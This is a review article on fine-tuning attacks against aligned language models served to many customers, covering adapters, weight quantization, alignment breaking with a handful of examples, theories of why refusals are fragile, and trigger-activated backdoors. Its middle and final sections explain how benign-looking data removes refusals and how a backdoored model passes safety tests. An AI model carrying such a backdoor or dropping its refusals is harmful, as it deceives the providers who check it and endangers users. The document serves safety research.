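# Fine-tuning attacks on aligned language models in multi-tenant services

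## How customised models are trained, stored and served

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and providers commonly sell it as a service. A customer sends examples of the answers it wants and gets access to a model that answers in that manner. In a fine-tuning attack, an attacker chooses the training data to change the model's behaviour. The usual target is an aligned model, which its developer has pre-trained on large amounts of text and then trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Examples that teach the model to comply with requests it used to refuse can undo this training, which is called alignment breaking. Other data can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or increase hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods.

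Most of these products are multi-tenant services, in which one provider runs customised models for many customers, or tenants, on shared hardware. These models usually share a single base model. Memory is scarce on such hardware, so providers often store a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in fewer bits than the training used. Users may therefore be talking to a compressed copy of the customised model, and safety test results from the uncompressed original may not hold for the copy.

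### From an uploaded file to a private endpoint

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a platform the company is now winding down, divides the customer's work into four steps: build a dataset of prompts with good answers, upload it, create a training job for a base model, and evaluate the result. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists only two required inputs, the name of a supported model and the ID of an uploaded file in JSONL, a text format with one example per line. For a chat model, an example normally has a system prompt (standing instructions), a user's message and the answer the customer wants. When training ends, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines and gives the customer a private endpoint, an address to which the customer's software can send requests.

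*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes customer fine-tuning as the second stage of a two-stage pipeline. The provider first aligns the model once for all customers, then fine-tunes the aligned model separately for each one. The customer's data is normally the last data the model is trained on, because providers do not usually repeat the alignment afterwards. This is partly because a full alignment run for every job would cost too much and partly because it might undo the customisation that the customer paid for.

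The training works on probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write *s* for the system prompt, *m* for the user's message, *a* for the supplied answer and Θ for the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts Θ to reduce the loss

L(Θ) = −Σ log P(*a* | *s*, *m*; Θ),

where the sum runs over all the examples in the file. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the log turns the loss into a sum over tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 90% it adds about 0.1. Training moves the weights in small steps in whatever direction makes the supplied answers more likely.

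The loss formula does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the training file pairs a dangerous request with a compliant reply, the loss falls as that reply becomes more probable, just as it would for a harmless reply. Protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a check on the data, a change to the training procedure or a test of the finished model.

### The delta and the adapter

Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and what remains is the delta:

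Δ = W_fine − W_base.

The delta contains everything that fine-tuning changed. If training could change every weight, the delta has as many entries as the model, though most of them are small in value.

What the delta contains depends on which model is the base. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) often uses a model that has only been pre-trained, Llama 2-7B, as the base and Meta's chat version as the fine-tuned model. The delta then includes the safety training, so shrinking or distorting it would threaten the model's refusals. In a fine-tuning service, the base is already aligned and the delta holds only the changes from the customer's data, so shrinking or distorting it might help to preserve the refusals.

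Many customers never train a full delta. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the base and learn the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. Together, B and A are called an adapter. B starts at zero, so the customised model is identical to the base until training changes it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take 354 GB as one base plus 100 adapters, compared with about 35 TB as separate models.

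Adapters have not replaced full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues examined 2,307 models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than a fifth reported using LoRA alone. Full deltas need a different kind of compression, because converting them to adapters after training can sharply reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues approximated the delta of Llama 2-7B Chat with rank-16 matrices, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 22.7 to 5.1.

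### One base, many tenants

An adapter can be used in two ways at serving time. The provider can add BA into the base weights and run the sum as an ordinary model, which costs no extra time per request but produces a complete copy for every tenant. Or it can keep the adapter apart and compute its contribution on the fly. For an input *x*, and with the order of multiplication that serving papers use, the second method computes

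*x*W + *x*AB,

where the expensive first term is the same calculation for everyone.

The savings come from that shared term. To generate each token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to read all the model's weights from memory, and with a single request most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, measured one generation step at 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Requests can share a step only if they use the same weights, so their system, Punica, keeps one copy of the base model on each GPU, runs requests from different tenants through it as a single batch, and adds each tenant's adapter term with a purpose-built routine. An adapter is only 0.1% to 1% of the size of the model and loads in about 2 milliseconds. Punica handled 12 times as much traffic as existing systems on the same hardware, while adding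 2 milliseconds per token.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps all the adapters in a server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. The number of tenants then depends on main memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory, and one GPU can serve thousands of adapters. The division between a shared base model and private adapters is still current. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, treat the base as public and the adapter as a trade secret, with different owners and different protection.

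### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. In the simplest 8-bit version, the allowed values are whole multiples of a step *t*, and the largest weight in the group sets the step:

*t* = max|*w*| / 127, and *w* becomes *t* · round(*w* / *t*).

The computer stores the whole number, between −127 and 127, and one copy of *t* for the group. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.201 becomes 0.200. At 4 bits, with only the whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step grows to about 0.09 and the same weight becomes 0.181.

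One very large weight stretches the step for all its neighbours, which is why practical methods work on small groups and add refinements. Four formats come up repeatedly in the safety experiments:

- **int8** rounds to 8-bit whole numbers as above. The version by Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, keeps the roughly 0.1% of dimensions with extreme values at 16 bits.
- **GPTQ**, by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a layer's weights in sequence, usually to 3 or 4 bits, and after each rounding adjusts the weights still to come so as to cancel the error.
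- **AWQ**, by Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, finds the 1% or so of weights that handle the strongest signals and scales them up before rounding, so that they lose less.
- **NF4** has 16 allowed values, which crowd together near zero because most weights are near zero, and one scale for every 64 weights, as *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes it.

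Models compressed with these methods remained good at general tasks, in tests that mostly measured how well they predict ordinary text. Such tests are a reasonable measure of quality, but they give little information about refusals and none about a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the test text.

Compressing the deltas saves GPU memory. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, still name this memory as a primary limit on serving, because its capacity and speed have grown more slowly than processing speed. At 16 bits, a weight takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB and 100 fully fine-tuned copies take 1,400 GB. If the provider keeps one 16-bit base and reduces each copy's delta to one bit per weight, the total is 14 GB plus 100 times 0.875 GB, or about 102 GB.

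Real savings are somewhat smaller. Liu and colleagues left the model's input and output layers uncompressed, and their delta for Llama 2-7B came to 1.24 GB. A hundred such deltas plus the base model would need about 137 GB, still only a tenth of the original figure. A service with a single tenant saves no memory, because it has to keep the base model in memory anyway.

### Three ways to compress a customised model

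When a model consists of base weights W and a delta Δ, "the quantized model" can mean several things. With Q denoting rounding, a provider can round the merged weights, Q(W+Δ), only the base, Q(W)+Δ, or only the delta, W+Q(Δ). The sizes below are for 100 customised copies of a 7-billion-weight model and ignore the small overhead for scales.

| Method | Typical form | Memory for 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
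| No compression | 16-bit full copies | 1,400 GB |
| Q(W+Δ) | 4-bit merged copies | 350 GB |
| Q(W)+Δ | 4-bit base, 16-bit adapters | about 5–18 GB |
| W+Q(Δ) | 16-bit base, 1-bit deltas | about 102 GB |

The figure in the third row is so low because the adapters were small to begin with. A rank-16 adapter takes an eighth of the space of a one-bit delta for the same 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so delta compression is useful mainly when customers have fine-tuned the whole model.

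The three methods also affect the customer's trained behaviour differently. In the 8-bit example, where the step is 0.005, rounding can erase or enlarge a fine-tuning change of 0.001. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.201 to 0.202, both values round to 0.200 and the change disappears. If it raises a weight from 0.202 to 0.203, the first value rounds to 0.200 and the second to 0.205, so the change becomes 0.005. Over millions of weights, these errors tend to offset each other, and Q(W+Δ) may behave much like the original, but the errors may not offset each other if somebody chose the weights with the rounding in mind.

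Q(W)+Δ keeps the change Δ exact but rounds the base weights W. The effect of this rounding depends on whether it happens before or after the adapter is trained. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) rounds the base to NF4 first and then trains a 16-bit adapter on top of it, so the rounding errors are already present during training. If an adapter is instead trained on a full-precision base (one whose weights keep their 16- or 32-bit training format) and then attached to a rounded one, the rounding introduces errors that were absent during training.

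W+Q(Δ) instead leaves the aligned base unchanged and quantises only the customer's change, so all the quantisation error is in that change. In the one-bit version, each entry of a delta matrix keeps its sign, but all entries are given the same magnitude. Providers can also combine the methods. When Liu and colleagues added one-bit deltas to a base already quantised with GPTQ, the chat model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 6.47 to 6.02.

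### Who the attacker is, and who gets hurt

The attacker is a customer who uploads a file of training data. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, assume that the customer chooses both the dataset and the training setup. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the data and the provider chooses the training settings. Actual services match one of these assumptions or fall between them. This affects how to interpret results, because an attack that needs an unusually high learning rate (the size of each training step) may be impossible where the provider fixes the rate.

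The provider has more power than an attacker, since it can filter the file, alter the training, test the finished model and decide how to compress it. But it does not know whether an attacker aims to break alignment, plant a backdoor or degrade factual answers, so a defence that works against only one of these leaves the others open. A harmful file may also have no attacker behind it. Huang and colleagues think it more common for customers to upload harmful material by accident, because they did not inspect their data or had no means to, and their definition extends to files that contain no harmful examples.

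One tenant's fine-tuning does not alter another tenant's model, because the base model is frozen and each request uses only its own tenant's adapter. A poisoned adapter therefore does not affect other tenants' answers. Noor and colleagues list leaks of prompts between tenants among the dangers of shared memory, but such leaks expose data without changing any tenant's weights.

When a customer wants a model without refusals for private use, the risk falls on the people that customer might harm with it. If the customised model sits behind a public product, the product's users are at risk, and they may not know that anyone fine-tuned it. The provider risks liability in both cases. Huang and colleagues even imagine a customer who breaks a model on purpose to frame the company, which could hardly deny responsibility for harmful text sent from its own servers. That motive seems rare, but the point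 about liability holds without it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish attackers who can only upload data to a service from those who publish a finished adapter for others to download. Victims choose to install the published adapter, and a single malicious file can reach many models. An attacker who publishes an adapter also controls its exact weights, which an ordinary customer of a fine-tuning service does not.

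### Counting successful attacks

Most experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For some backdoors, this is easy to measure. If the attacker wanted a fixed sentence at the start of every triggered answer, researchers can check whether each answer begins with it.

Researchers usually measure harmfulness with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer alongside a set of scoring rules and gives a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). Liu and colleagues use GPT-4, and cite earlier work in which such a judge reached a consistency score of 0.792 with human annotators. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a model that mostly refuses from one that mostly complies, but a gap of a few points between two methods could be noise from the judge. Huang and colleagues instead use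 a trained classifier that labels each output harmful or not, so their harmful score and a judge's average are different quantities.

The cut-off for a successful attack can also vary. Liu and colleagues require a score above 3 in their alignment-breaking tests but 3 or above in their tests of harmful backdoors, so an answer that scores exactly 3 counts as a success only in the backdoor tests.

The average mark can be checked against the success rate. If only marks of 4 and 5 count as successes, every failure has a mark of 3 or less, so the average cannot exceed 3 plus twice the success rate. Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.86 and a success rate of 27% for one attacked Llama 2 model. That average requires a success rate of at least 43%, so the two figures cannot both follow the stated rule.

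## Alignment breaking: the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Most later research on alignment breaking builds on experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned two aligned models on small files of examples and counted how many harmful requests each model fulfilled before and after. They could reach GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the one setting they controlled was the number of epochs (passes through the training file). Meta had published the weights of the other model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, so they trained it themselves and updated every weight.

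The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits, such as malware, fraud and privacy violations. Qi and colleagues left out a few prohibited categories, including medical diagnosis, because the unmodified models mostly answered those requests. GPT-4 scored the answers, using instructions that included the usage policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the top score of 5, which GPT-4 was told to give only to answers that do exactly what the user wanted.

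Each model had the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the change in its score. The prompts varied between datasets, which is why the starting rates in the table below also vary.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
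| 10 examples with no openly harmful text, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

### Ten examples for twenty cents

The openly harmful files paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Qi and colleagues took these pairs from a public collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output, and checked that none of them appeared in the test. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, all ten fit in a single batch, so five epochs updated the weights five times.

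The model must already have learned most of the material from pre-training, and the fine-tuning changed whether it refused. Ten examples cannot teach a model how to answer 330 unseen requests in 11 categories. This also helps to explain why a hundred examples or fewer undid most of the effect of the very large amount of safety data the developers had used.

The second kind of file contained ten handwritten examples with no openly harmful text, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. This attack depended more on the length of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs and 49.1% after five, while Llama 2's peaked at 72.1% after five. This result shows that checking a file for harmful content is not enough to prevent this attack.

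The attacked models also remained useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, and to 6.62 after training on the ten examples without harmful text.

The LoRA results are especially relevant to multi-tenant services, since many of them train adapters. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 had a harmfulness rate of 80.6% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning. With the ten examples that had no harmful text, the rates were 67.3% and 72.1%, respectively. However, Qi and colleagues searched for the LoRA settings that worked best, and the learning rate they chose was 20 times the one they used for full fine-tuning. An attacker can't choose that rate on a service where the provider fixes it.

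### Losing refusals by accident

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's 15,000 or so. Neither collection is meant to weaken a model's safety training, but after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with almost a third of the harmful requests. Llama 2 also refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained it on image-and-text data to answer questions about pictures, the share it fully complied with rose from 0% to 18.8%.

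This effect is smaller than that of the deliberate attacks, but it is arguably harder for a provider to deal with. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students. The company's data is clean, so a check on the file finds nothing. The tutor answers questions about schoolwork as intended, so the company has little reason to test it with requests about weapons or fraud, and may assume that the original developer has dealt with those. Threatening to ban malicious customers does not help either, because the company means no harm.

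Qi and colleagues first removed examples that matched safety-related phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, so the models saw few or no refusals during training. The rates in the table are therefore for the filtered datasets, not the published ones. This affects how far the result carries over to real customers, although a customer's file for a narrow task probably contains no refusals either.

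The harmfulness rate also depended on the training settings. The 16.1% for Llama 2 came from the officially recommended settings. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches of 16 examples instead of 128, the harmfulness rate was 46.4%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 31.8% after one epoch on Alpaca to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted by then and had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

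The loss was also uneven across types of request. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories in both models, so a provider that tests a customised model on only a few types of request could easily miss the damage.

### What the harmfulness rate leaves out

To check GPT-4's judgments, four of the researchers scored 400 answers by hand. They measured agreement between the scores with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.792, the consistency score quoted in the previous section, when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful with the cut at 3. On the full five-point scale it was only 0.539. The higher figure does not measure agreement on whether an answer gets a 4 or a 5, which the harmfulness rate depends on.

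Judge error hardly matters for the main result, because it could not plausibly turn 1.8% into 88.8%. It matters more for the ordinary datasets. With 330 requests, a rate of 16% has a margin of about 4 percentage points from sampling error alone, and judge error would add to that. The difference between 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly is therefore not good evidence that Alpaca is more dangerous.

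Cheaper scoring methods have larger problems. A common one searches each answer for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts any answer without them as a success for the attacker. Qi and colleagues found errors in both directions. The search counted some answers as refusals when they gave full instructions and then added that the activity was illegal. It also counted an answer as harmful when a user asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and the model wrote one concluding that there was no link. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch on Alpaca, the phrase search counted 44.6% of answers as harmful, while the judge counted 31.8%.

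Every test consisted of one request and one answer. Some of the source conversations had several turns, and Qi and colleagues rewrote them so that a compliant model would produce the harmful material in its first answer. Real users can follow up, rephrase a request or split it into parts that look innocent. A model that refuses all 330 requests might still comply on a later attempt, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is unsafe.

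It is also hard to tell how much a harmful answer would help anyone. A score of 5 means the answer does what the user asked and breaks the policy. GPT-4 did not test whether the instructions would work, so a confident but wrong recipe could score as highly as a correct one. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weigh the size of the harms, and that judging realism would take experts in each field. The harmfulness rate is a good measure of lost refusals but a much weaker measure of how dangerous the model has become.

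### The same question on newer models

Researchers have since run similar experiments on models newer than those in the 2023 tests. For their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tried a published attack on two small models, using ten harmless question-and-answer pairs about everyday subjects. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused 74% of 50 harmful requests before the attack and 6% afterwards, while Qwen3 4B Instruct went from 100% to 22%. They scored the answers by searching for refusal phrases, which measures how often the models refused but not whether their answers were useful.

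That attack uses a training procedure designed to do damage. Li and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples, as an ordinary customer might. On 100 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% and Qwen's went from 100% to 99%, so this training caused no meaningful loss of refusals. When they mixed 250 openly harmful pairs into the 5,000 examples, the refusal rates fell to 4% for Llama and 6% for Qwen. The deliberate attack therefore still works, at least on models of this size.

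Wang, Hu and colleagues found further evidence of this in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026). They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and had an LLM judge score the answers from 1 to 5. After training on ordinary Alpaca data, the models averaged 1.00 to 1.13 on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, so they refused nearly everything. Training on openly harmful data raised the averages to about 4.6 to 4.7. The 2023 data with no openly harmful text had little effect, with averages of 1.00 to 1.26. This does not prove that newer models resist that data, because Qi and colleagues tested with the same system prompt they had used in training, and a rerun under other conditions might not reproduce their figures.

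Wang and colleagues did find harmless data that weakened refusals. It consisted of harmless requests that the aligned model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. On AdvBench, the three models averaged between 2.08 and 2.82 after training on it. In a further test, they made four versions of one small dataset with identical answers, differing in how often the model refused the requests before training:

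| Requests refused before training | Average harm score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The researchers conclude that the risk depends partly on what the data trains the model to stop doing. If the examples repeatedly replace a refusal with an answer, the model may learn to refuse less in general, even though every example is harmless. Each row of results comes from a single training run, so the overall rise is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring rows.

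The same study also shows that a refusal count can mislead. In one run, 94% of the answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harm score was 2.47 out of 5. Even if every refusal scored 1, the other answers averaged less than 2.6, so many of them gave little harmful help.

Full fine-tuning weakened safety far more than LoRA did in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used just 100 random Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6% with full fine-tuning and fell to 4.5% with LoRA.

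The evidence does not show that adapters prevent accidental loss. When Guo and colleagues increased the data to 5,000 examples, Llama reached 44.8% with LoRA, though Qwen reached only 9.1%. In 2023, Llama 2 had done worse on Alpaca with LoRA (25.2%) than with full fine-tuning (16.1%), under different settings.

The choice of model can also matter more than the method. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 100 school mathematics problems. The average harm score of Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while that of Llama 3.2 3B stayed at 1.10.

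Full fine-tuning may also damage the model as a whole. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after those 100 examples. A customer might well notice that drop and discard the model. Qwen lost most of its refusals but fewer than 5 points on the same exam, so the change would be harder to spot.

The 2023 finding about deliberate attacks has held up well. The finding about ordinary data still holds for some models and settings but not others, and nobody can yet predict which customers will be affected. All these 2026 experiments used open models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

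### Why so little data is enough

The several explanations of why refusals are so fragile are partly compatible, since they deal with different things: the position in the answer, the path training takes through the space of possible weights, and the layers of the network.

One common view is that the first few tokens of an answer determine whether the model refuses. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with agreement will probably continue with help. If so, safety training needs to change only the probabilities of the first few tokens, and a handful of fine-tuning examples can reverse the change.

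If this is right, forcing a broken model to begin with an apology should restore many of its refusals. Guo and colleagues tried this on two versions of Llama 3.1 that had received extra safety training and then lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The forced apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The opening clearly matters a great deal, but it doesn't account for all the unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack that bypasses defences that protect only the opening tokens.

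**Curvature.** Springer and colleagues start from a puzzle. Earlier work suggests that safety is sensitive to only a few directions of change in the weights. In a space with billions of dimensions, an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss them. They write the damage to a skill such as refusing as

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where Δθ is the change in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. If F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest, only movement in those few does much harm.

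Their answer is that training does not follow a straight line. Write *g* for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and ∇*g* for how that gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time *t*, the change in the weights is roughly

Δθ ≈ −*t g* + ½ *t*² (∇*g*) *g*.

The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions. The second comes from the curvature of the loss and can bend the path towards them. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with *t*², and the damage, which depends on the square of that movement, grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. With openly harmful data, the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, so the damage grows with *t*².

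This would explain why ordinary data can seem harmless for a while and then suddenly do damage. But Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law itself. It applies only to early training and assumes that the aligned model is already perfect at the skill. Their theorem also leaves an error that can be as large as the third power of the update's size. For small *t*, that error could outweigh a fourth-power term, so the law holds only where the error is negligible.

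They did test the structure that the theory relies on, and found that F is concentrated in a few directions. They then scored how far each of seven fine-tuning datasets had moved the weights in those directions. Under full fine-tuning, the datasets that did more harm mostly had higher scores, with one clear exception. Under LoRA there was no clear relationship, which is a serious gap for anyone running a service built on adapters. The score also requires the finished weights, so it could help a provider audit a model after training but not decide whether to reject a job beforehand.

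Guo and colleagues argue that a model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning has broken its refusals. In their account, safety training connects this detection to a refusal in the last layers of the network, and fine-tuning disturbs the connection. If they are right, the internal signs of refusal should survive, the important changes should occur in the late layers, and refusals should be easy to restore.

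They tested all three. They measured how strongly each layer leaned towards refusal or compliance, and found that the refusal signal still rose through the network after fine-tuning, but the compliance signal now rose higher. Ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from 100 ordinary ones (a later section covers repair).

To find where the change happened, researchers copied the safe model's internal state into the broken model, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, but a high figure is expected there because that state determines the next token almost by itself. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, since it places much of the change late in the network.

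Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples do the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. Selecting the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict reduced unsafe answers in the standard Llama model but did not make the data safe. The rate fell from 76.2% to 52.7% when conflict was measured one way. It fell only to 66.7% when conflict was measured another way, and in a version with extra safety training the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones.

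The same result is a problem for Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is that the model learns to stop refusing. They found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Guo and colleagues broke, refuses 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A hundred random Alpaca examples therefore contain hardly any refusals to train away, yet full fine-tuning on them removed most of the model's safety. Learning to stop refusing may explain the damage from some harmless datasets, but the damage here must have another cause.

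Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate set of directions for safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. If there were one, a provider could protect safety by removing the part of every customer's update that lies in those directions. To test this, they took the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version and extracted the directions in which it was strongest. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the update that lay in those directions.

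Removing the alignment directions from an update reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but it lowered mathematics scores more. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead kept only the part of an update that lay in the alignment directions, harmful training made the model more harmful, and useful training made it more useful, than the same amount of movement in random directions did. The model seems to learn easily in these directions, whatever it is learning.

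This is consistent with the finding that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, because a few directions can serve several purposes. But it casts doubt on the curvature account, in which Springer and colleagues assume that the first training step nearly misses the sensitive directions. They did not test this assumption in their experiments. If refusals share their directions with ordinary skills, training on an ordinary task could disturb refusals from the first step, even if the training path does not curve.

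Ponkshe and colleagues looked only for linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a nonlinear way. For now, a provider that tries to protect refusals by blocking certain directions should expect its customized models to get worse at the tasks customers paid for.

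## Backdoors: behaviour that appears only with a trigger

A model that has lost its refusals will probably fail its first safety test. An attacker who expects a test can instead plant a backdoor, so that the model still refuses harmful requests unless the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a writing style or a topic. A later section covers backdoors that appear only when someone rounds the model's weights.

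### Harmful and targeted backdoors

In a harmful backdoor, the trigger switches off the model's refusals. Usually only the attacker knows the trigger, so this kind of backdoor suits a customer who wants a model that passes the provider's checks and then answers dangerous requests.

In a targeted backdoor, the trigger makes the model produce specific text or make a specific decision, such as labelling a film review positive regardless of its content. The output may look harmless, so a test for harmful content can miss it even if the test includes the trigger. Ordinary users may type the trigger without knowing what it does. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained medical adapters to recommend a drug of the attacker's choice in response to certain prompts. With 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training data, the adapters did so more than 92.5% of the time. In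 another test, a backdoored agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) downloaded a harmless stand-in for malware in up to 86% of attempts.

Li and colleagues used a topic as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the Alpaca data. Their three small models added a fixed line of code to between 64.5% and 71.5% of answers on that topic, and to no more than 1.5% of answers on similar topics. A second version was meant to make the models negative about a public figure, but about 70% of their answers were positive, perhaps because the model that wrote the poisoned examples had made them too favourable.

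### Testing with and without the trigger

To measure a backdoor, researchers run the same prompts twice, once with the trigger and once without. They calculate the attack success rate from the triggered prompts alone. The false activation rate is the share of untriggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour. The difference between the two rates measures how far the behaviour depends on the trigger:

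trigger effect = P(behaviour | trigger) − P(behaviour | no trigger).

A high attack success rate with the trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor without the rate when the trigger is absent, because a model that no longer refused anything would answer nearly everything in both cases. Researchers also measure accuracy on normal tasks, since users would soon abandon a model that performed them badly.

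Suppose a provider rejects any customised model that answers more than 5% of 400 harmful requests. An invented example shows how a backdoored model could pass:

| Harmful requests answered | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 of 400 | 2 of 400 |
| Customised model | 4 of 400 | 380 of 400 |

The provider does not know the trigger, so it can fill in only the "without trigger" column. The customised model answers 1% of the harmful requests and passes the test, although the trigger raises that share by 94 percentage points. Testing 40,000 requests instead of 400 would measure the 1% more precisely but would not show how the model behaves with the trigger. Monitoring the model in use would not help much either, because if one harmful request in 10,000 carries the trigger, the share that the model answers rises only from 1% to 1.0094%.

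Guessing the trigger is also impractical if it is an arbitrary phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all would take about four years at a million tries per second. Phrases that resemble the trigger sometimes work too, which improves the odds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector that runs probes on an adapter, but the detector works only if some of the probes are close to the unknown trigger.

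### A backdoor planted through a commercial service

Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They added the same short nonsense phrase to every request in the 100 openly harmful examples from their earlier attack. They then mixed in 100 harmful requests without the phrase, each paired with a refusal, and trained the model on all 200 examples.

In Qi and colleagues' test of 330 harmful requests, 6 of the original model's answers (1.8%) received the top harm score. The backdoored model gave 14 such answers (4.2%) without the trigger phrase and 209 (63.3%) with it. A provider that saw only the 4.2% might attribute the small rise to ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues don't report a figure for the original model with the phrase, which a complete comparison would need, but a few meaningless words are very unlikely to account for a gap of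 59 percentage points on their own.

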